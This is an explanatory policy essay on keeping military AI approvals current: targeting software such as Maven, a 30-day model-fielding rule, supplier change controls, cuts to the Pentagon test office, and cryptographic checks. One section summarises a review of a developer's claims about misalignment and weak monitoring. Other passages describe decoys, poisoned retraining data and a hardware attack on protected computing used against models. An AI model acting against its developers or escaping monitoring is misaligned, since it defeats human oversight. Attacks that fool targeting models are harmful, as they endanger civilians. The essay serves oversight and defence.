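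According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states instead decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it should contain or whether it would be binding. Because the convention works by consensus, any member can cause another delay at a later meeting.

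Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, said the delay puts civilians at risk because armies are already using AI for targeting. In the meantime, no treaty requires a state to retest a weapon after retraining it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the protocol to review new weapons, but each state decides for itself whether a retrained weapon counts as new.

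### Software that picks targets but isn't a weapon

The Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen and helps staff find targets and assign weapons to them. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyse drone video.

US forces used Maven in the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. The Washington Post reported in March that the system, which included Anthropic's language model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, provided their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The US said it had struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, though many teams were working at once and planners had chosen some of the targets beforehand. The military says that people make the final decision on every strike.

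Targeting software like Maven can fall outside Directive 3000.09, which doesn't apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Maven recommends a target, a person approves it, and an aircraft that may have no AI drops the bomb.

The directive lists "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets" among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. If a drone's onboard computer ranks three lorries for its operator, the directive covers the drone, and the navy or army must retest it after a change. A program at headquarters that ranks 300 buildings performs the same function, so it seems odd that running on a separate computer may exempt it.

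Suppose such a program lists 300 possible targets a day and staff have time to examine the top 60. After an update to the underlying model, 20 of the top 60 are different. A person still approves every strike, but staff never see the other 240 sites, so the update has changed which buildings they consider bombing. If the new model gives more weight to the number of vehicles parked outside, markets and schools might move up the list. Testing whether staff can still reject a bad target would be useful, but it would not test the ranking.

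*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Just Security favors keeping the directive's basic categories and tightening the definitions. Classifying Maven as a semi-autonomous weapon would be a modest change that would close the most important gap. Under the current rules, it would bring Maven under the testing section but not the senior review, from which semi-autonomous weapons are exempt.

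Requiring a weapons review for all software that contributes to an attack would cover almost any military software. A weather forecast, for example, affects which targets an aircraft can reach, but few people would want a weapons review of forecasting software. A workable rule would be to require review of software that identifies or ranks particular people, vehicles or buildings as targets.

Article 36 is broader than the directive, because it covers "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that states should review decision-support systems under it. But each state decides for itself whether to do so, and the US isn't bound by the article. The question doesn't arise for JSP 936's own requirements, which cover military AI whether or not it is part of a weapon.

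NSPM-11 requires testing of all AI that the national security agencies adopt, including Maven, and the law of war applies to every strike that follows from a Maven recommendation. But there may be no specific public rule requiring anyone to retest Maven's target rankings when the underlying model changes.

### Thirty days to field a new model

The models in such systems may soon change often. In January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued a new AI strategy. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the strategy requires the latest frontier models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. According to *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a summary by Carahsoft, which resells software to the government, the strategy also creates a Barrier Removal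 Board that can waive "non-statutory requirements".

The duty to retest in Directive 3000.09 isn't set by statute, so the board could apparently waive it, although the directive has its own procedure for waiving senior reviews. The board can't waive the federal law that requires operational testing of major weapon programmes before full production, but a new language model inside an existing planning tool is rarely such a programme. NSPM-11 came later and has the president's authority, so its call for rigorous testing should limit what the board can do, but it doesn't specify how much testing is needed.

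Suppose a team needs 5 days to approve a new model's security, 5 to connect it to a targeting tool, 14 to compare its rankings with the old model's on past cases, and 10 for an exercise with the staff who will use it. Done one after another, these steps take 34 days. If the deadline is sooner, the team can miss it, run some steps at the same time, shorten the tests or ask for a waiver. Only missing the deadline or running steps at the same time keeps all the evidence, and running steps at the same time works only if the exercise doesn't reveal a fault that forces the team to start over.

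The case for approving changes quickly is that the old model may be less safe than the new one. If a new version is better at telling an ambulance from a military lorry, delaying it allows avoidable mistakes to continue. In Ukraine, both sides have changed their drones and jamming equipment within weeks, so a system that takes a year to approve may be useless by the time it arrives. NSPM-11 says that "undue bureaucracy" slowed the adoption of AI while competitors fielded their own systems with little regard for human oversight. If that is right, American caution leaves the less careful side with better tools and doesn't keep AI out of war.

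Delay also carries a risk, because soldiers who can use a better model on their own phones than at work may be tempted to do so, with no testing or security. NSPM-11 is meant to close this gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Making a model available for translation and paperwork can meet the 30-day rule without putting an untested model in charge of anything dangerous. This early use would also show users where the model tends to fail.

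Critics argue that a new version of a learned model can be better on average but worse in the cases that matter, and that public tests of science and programming provide very little evidence of whether it confuses a water tower with a missile launcher. They also object that the deadline runs from the day a company releases its product, regardless of how long a proper test takes. If a commander must use the new model by day 30, a tester who finds a worrying result on day 28 is under great pressure to call it minor.

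Oversight appears not to have kept pace. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) summarises an October audit by the Government Accountability Office. In 2022 the Pentagon listed 64 tasks for using AI responsibly. By April 2026 it had finished about 55% of them, leaving 29 undone, although it had aimed to finish 76% by the end of the previous fiscal year. In February, only three of the ten posts in the division responsible for this work were filled. The auditors also found that the department counted completed tasks but did not measure whether they made its AI more trustworthy.

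By contrast, Carahsoft says the AI office must report to senior leaders every month on how quickly it fields AI. Officials tend to improve the numbers their superiors see. A monthly figure for speed with no matching figure for errors will push them to field AI faster, even if everyone wants safe systems.

Others have objected on political grounds. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to civil liberties. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed.

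Both sides are partly right, because they are mostly thinking of different uses. A 30-day deadline is reasonable for a model that drafts supply orders, where a person will notice most mistakes and can easily correct them, but much less reasonable for one that ranks targets. The Pentagon could keep the deadline for general access and use test results to decide when a new model enters a targeting tool. In an emergency, a commander could still ask for the new version early, but somebody would have to sign for any skipped tests.

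### When suppliers may not change their own models

The 30-day target concerns changes the government wants, but NSPM-11 also restricts changes it hasn't approved. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that US personnel depend on.

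NSPM-11 could solve a problem that commercial customers have had for years. A hiring vendor may not find out that its supplier has changed a model's filters or moved it to different servers. The supplier of a military model would have to get the government's permission before making such changes. The government could then test the new version, compare it with the recorded baseline and refuse it if it ranked targets worse. The supplier also couldn't retire the old version with 60 days' notice during a war.

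The wording covers what a company is able to do, so a promise to ask first is not enough. A company that runs a model on its own servers can always change it or switch it off, even if its contract forbids this. To comply fully, an agency would probably need a copy on computers that the government controls, or a technical lock that requires the agency's agreement. If a company repeatedly acts against the policy, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law allows, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

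The same protection can slow down a repair. Suppose a supplier discovers that painting certain words on a building's roof makes its model move the building to the top of the target list. The supplier writes a fix and gives it to commercial customers the next day, but the military version has to wait for approval. If officials take two weeks and the retest takes one, staff must spend three weeks using a model with a known fault or working without it. Once the commercial fix is public, an enemy can study it to find out what the fault was.

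The memorandum doesn't define "materially" either. A cautious supplier might fill the approval queue with requests for every small correction. A less cautious one might decide that a new safety filter isn't material, even though it changes which questions the model will answer. Letting the party that makes a change decide whether it is minor is a familiar problem, and it is harder here because officials may not be able to see inside the model to check.

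An advance change plan like those the FDA uses would help. The contract could list the repairs that a supplier may propose at short notice, such as blocking a newly discovered attack, and the tests that each must pass. An official would have to decide on each proposal within a day, and the government would keep the previous version in case the repair caused new problems. The contract should at least require the supplier to report unforeseen faults immediately, so that commanders can stop relying on the affected function while they wait for a repair. NSPM-11 requires approval for the repair but does not explicitly require the supplier to report the fault.

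## Checking systems that are secret and under attack

Secrecy and enemies each make military AI hard to reassess. Secrecy limits who can see a system, its test data and its failures, so fewer people can notice that an approval is out of date. Enemies deliberately change the conditions a system works in, so its performance can fall even if its software stays the same. A system that picks targets has both problems, but either can occur alone. A spy agency's payroll program is secret, but nobody is trying to fool it. Criminals try to fool a bank's fraud filter every day, but the bank's regulator can inspect it.

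### What secrecy removes

With civilian systems, people outside the company can often spot a problem, as nurses did with Epic's sepsis alerts, or test a new version themselves, as researchers later did. Secrecy prevents most of this. A navy is unlikely to publish how often its uncrewed boat mistakes a trawler for a missile boat, and no university can repeat the test without the model and the images. Reports of near misses stay classified. A fisherman who escapes an attack may never learn that software selected his boat as a target, so he can't challenge the decision. Challenges from people like him are the hardest check to replace, because a government can't give security clearance to everyone the system might hurt, as it can to an expert who reads the test results.

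### Who checks instead

In the US, the main independent check on weapons tests is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created it in 1983 because, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), legislators were concerned that the armed services were testing weapons inadequately and that Congress wasn't getting the information it needed. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, and the U.S. Code gives the director access to any department records he or she considers necessary. But the secretary can cut the office's staff, which could leave too few people to use that access.

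Other reviewers have different weaknesses. The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate classified programmes, but the defence secretary can block an investigation on national security grounds and must then explain the decision to Congress. President Trump dismissed the inspector general, along with many others, in January 2025. Committees in Congress can summon officials and withhold money, but they depend heavily on what the department tells them. Auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, can show that an office has too few testers, but they don't normally run a targeting model to find its errors.

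Outside experts with security clearances have more technical skill. They include the JASON group of scientists and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that supplies DOT&E with analysts and manages its test data. However, the government pays them, chooses most of the questions they study and controls what they can publish.

Allies can help too. A country that buys the uncrewed boat has a strong reason to find its faults, and may have its own test range. But it can test only the version the seller is willing to export, and both governments may prefer to keep an embarrassing result secret.

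Having several reviewers doesn't help much if each looks at a different part. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that passes two separate reviews. The security team looks for ordinary software vulnerabilities but doesn't check whether altered images can fool the model. The safety board checks the mechanical parts but doesn't consider what the robot would do if it were fooled. The researchers, who work for the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, want all the evidence in one assurance case. Secrecy makes that harder, because a reviewer with clearance to assess the robot may not be allowed to know about the attack.

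NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum on military AI, keeps most of the checking inside the government. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, both see merit in making commanders accountable for AI. But Nguyen wants Congress to put into law both the assurance rules and funding for independent evaluation, and Horowitz warns that accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, add that the memorandum makes assurance one of its four pillars but does not assign responsibility for it to an office or provide money for it.

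### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military staff. He wrote in the order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), that an internal review had found redundant work that made it harder to get the best weapons to troops quickly. He said the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

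The office had 126 authorised civilian posts at the time, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the number had recovered to 45 by September 2025. The recovery was uneven across units, according to the breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

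| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The units' posts in May 2025 add up to 89, so the figure of 126 probably includes posts outside them. The cyber team is nearly back to its old size, while the land team has about a quarter of its former posts.

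The number of weapon programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The Pentagon had cancelled or merged some, but officials dropped others because they decided oversight was no longer necessary. The office also oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on a faster purchasing route, and some of its staff told GAO that the armed services could use that route to avoid certain tests.

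Hegseth's order also stopped IDA's contract, which disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the office lost some of the secure rooms where its staff can handle secret material. Either problem would slow down a retest of a classified system. The remaining staff said they had to cover more programmes, including some in fields they didn't know well, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. They were describing a risk rather than a known failure, and they have an obvious interest in a larger office.

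Hegseth has defended the general approach: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He has a point, since a soldier who has no defence against drones because the Pentagon is still testing one is also in danger. But cutting testers doesn't make a weapon work sooner, and if the weapon has a hidden fault, the soldier bears that acquisition risk too.

Critics also doubt the stated reasons for the cuts. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, Trump's proposed missile shield, had partly triggered them. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross warned that the cuts put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, according to *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (Bloomberg Government, 2025).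 They said in a letter that, as of May 2026, the department had still provided no analysis to justify the decision (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

Congress has resisted, so far with limited effect. Its defence act for 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. In June 2026, the office was still analysing its workforce and workload. The office describes its year more positively in DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report*, saying it took a leading role in coordinating tests of whole "kill chains", the linked systems that find, track and attack a target. Such tests could catch the kind of problem that arose in the hospital with four connected systems.

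In May 2026, just after the cuts, the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry say it did not expand its evaluation capacity to match. If each supplier released a new model every two months, there would be 48 versions to check each year.

### The withdrawn test reports

On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its website. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg, says the office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal and readers now need a military access card. A defence official defended the removal by saying that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

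The worry is reasonable. One report might mention that a radar struggles in heavy rain and another that a missile depends on that radar, and an AI system could search 25 years of reports for such combinations in minutes. But foreign intelligence services had years to copy the old reports, and POGO, a watchdog group, found that anyone who knew the files' addresses could still open them on the Pentagon's website on August 17. The removal therefore mostly hindered ordinary readers. POGO also thinks the removal broke the law, which requires an unclassified version of each annual report and the public posting of reports to Congress.

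Congress may intervene here too. An earlier House version of the 2027 defence bill, on the website Bill Sponsor, had a section on the office's deputy directors, whose posts the reorganisation had eliminated. The December 2026 text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was not yet law. In it, the title of that section also mentions the "availability of annual reports". Another section concerns a repository for test data, which could make the office less dependent on a contractor.

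Test conditions are more sensitive than overall results. If a navy reveals that it tested its boat only in daylight and in waves of up to two metres, an enemy knows to attack at night in rough seas. But if the navy announces only that the boat "passed", nobody outside the navy can tell whether it was tested at night, and a programme office that is behind schedule has a reason to skip those tests.

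A sensible compromise would be for the navy to publish the version tested, the date, the testers' names or office, the number of trials and the pass mark, and to give cleared reviewers the full conditions and every failure. Before the tests begin, the navy could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the complete test plan, which is a short code calculated from the document. The code reveals nothing useful if the navy adds random text to prevent guessing. An inspector who later reads the plan can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody made the tests easier after seeing the results.

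### How withheld evidence changed a civilian review

Anthropic's 2026 risk report shows how much withheld evidence can matter. The company claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models acting against their developers' intentions) was low. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right. But examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

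METR also thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. An approval based on limited capability needs to be reviewed again whenever a more capable model arrives. An outsider who read only the public report could have agreed with its conclusion but trusted the monitoring too much, and so might have seen less need to check again. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

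METR told the public which way the hidden examples had moved its opinion without describing them. A military reviewer with clearance could do the same by saying whether the classified results make a targeting system look better or worse than the published summary does. METR needs a company's cooperation to see hidden material, whereas DOT&E has a legal right to see it but may lack the staff to use that right.

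### Checking a model without seeing it

A cryptographic fingerprint can also show that the fielded model is the one testers approved. Changing a single weight changes the whole fingerprint, and if the method is secure, nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same fingerprint. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a computer that processes one gigabyte a second could check it in under two and a half minutes.

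But a match shows only that the file is the same. The boat's thresholds, filters, written instructions and chip drivers need their own fingerprints. The inspector also has to trust the computer that displays the fingerprint, since a rigged program could show the old one while running a new model.

Protected hardware is meant to solve that problem. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't normally read, then sign a statement of which program ran. A ministry could load its secret model, a tester could load secret test images, and only the agreed scores would come out. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype of such an audit and used it to run benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested models with 8 to 70 billion weights and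 found that the protection slowed most typical queries by less than 7%.

The protection is weaker against someone who can open the machine's case. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD machines, sometimes including the keys that sign the statements. This is a serious problem for military use, because the ministry under review usually owns the building that houses the machine. An ally that wanted to rely on the scores might insist on a machine that both countries guard.

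A zero-knowledge proof doesn't need trusted hardware. The ministry first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works much like a fingerprint. For each test, its computer then produces a mathematical proof that the committed model gave the stated answer, and anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

The drawback is computing time. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that their system could prove one run of a 13-billion-weight model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 test cases would take more than ten days on one machine. Proofs for smaller models are much quicker. zkGPT (2025) needed less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, an early language model about a hundredth the size of the 13-billion-weight model. The method may therefore be practical for a small network that recognises ships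 long before it is practical for the language model in a targeting tool.

Protected hardware and proofs don't show whether the test was good. A ministry could prove that its model scored 100% on 1,000 easy images, so the tester has to choose the images, and someone with clearance has to judge whether they were hard enough.

### When the enemy changes

These techniques can confirm that the software is unchanged, but an enemy can make an unchanged system unsafe. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, explains why traditional testing is poorly suited to this threat. An aircraft goes through technical tests, then tests under realistic conditions, and testing eventually ends. An AI model will meet conditions missing from its training data, so the study recommends continuing to test it in service.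 It also recommends that aircraft and other platforms record their sensor data when a model fails, so that engineers can retrain the model and test the new version on both the old conditions and the new ones.

The study found that the Air Force had no standard process for testing and maintaining AI. It also pointed out that units near the front may lack the bandwidth to send data home, so they may have to retrain and retest models themselves. Two bases could then end up with different versions. Later work by Kapusta and colleagues gives the same basic advice, that a system's approval should depend on rechecking it periodically or after particular events.

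Suppose the uncrewed boat finds 94% of missile boats in tests. The enemy then disguises half its missile boats, and the uncrewed boat finds only 20% of the disguised ones, which lowers its overall rate to 57%. If the navy repeats its original test, the result will still be 94%, because neither the software nor the test images have changed. Repeating old tests is a good way to check a software update, but the navy needs new test cases when the enemy changes tactics.

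The navy can't count on performance data to reveal the problem either, because the boat doesn't record the missile boats it fails to notice. It is safer to decide in advance which enemy actions will trigger a retest.

| Event | Evidence in doubt | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy uses a new decoy or disguise | Recognition rates from older images | Recognition of the new decoy, from photographs, replicas or simulation |
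| The enemy jams signals in a new way | Trials that assumed working radio or navigation | The whole boat under similar jamming |
| The enemy captures a boat | Any claim that relies on the enemy not knowing the model | Attacks by a friendly team with full access to a copy |
| Someone leaks the test conditions | Results in conditions the enemy can now avoid | New conditions that the enemy doesn't know |

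The capture of a boat deserves the fastest response, even if performance hasn't fallen yet. Enemy engineers may be able to copy the model and try millions of disguises on it in private until one fools it. If every boat in the fleet runs the same weights, that disguise will probably work on all of them. Retraining may help, but a disguise that fools one model often fools a similar one.

Retraining on battlefield data gives the enemy another way to attack the model. The National Academies warn that retraining on corrupted or poisoned data can make a model much worse, especially if nobody detects the attack. For example, an enemy could repeatedly sail harmless boats with missile launchers painted on their decks, so that the retrained model learns to ignore real launchers. Testers therefore need some images whose origin they can verify, and they should keep these out of the retraining data.

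An enemy who knows what triggers a reassessment can exploit it too. If every new decoy takes the boats out of service for two weeks, the enemy can sideline them with a few sheets of painted plywood. The first response should usually be a temporary restriction, such as requiring a person to confirm each target, while testers find out whether the decoy works.

Secrecy can stop a good trigger for reassessment from working. The intelligence analyst who discovers a new decoy may not know which AI systems it could fool, and the boat's testers may not have clearance for the source that revealed it. Someone with access to both the intelligence and the details of the AI systems has to make the connection, and needs enough technical knowledge to see why it matters. Breaking Defense reported that electronic warfare, which includes jamming, was one of the fields in which DOT&E lacked expertise after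 the 2025 cuts.
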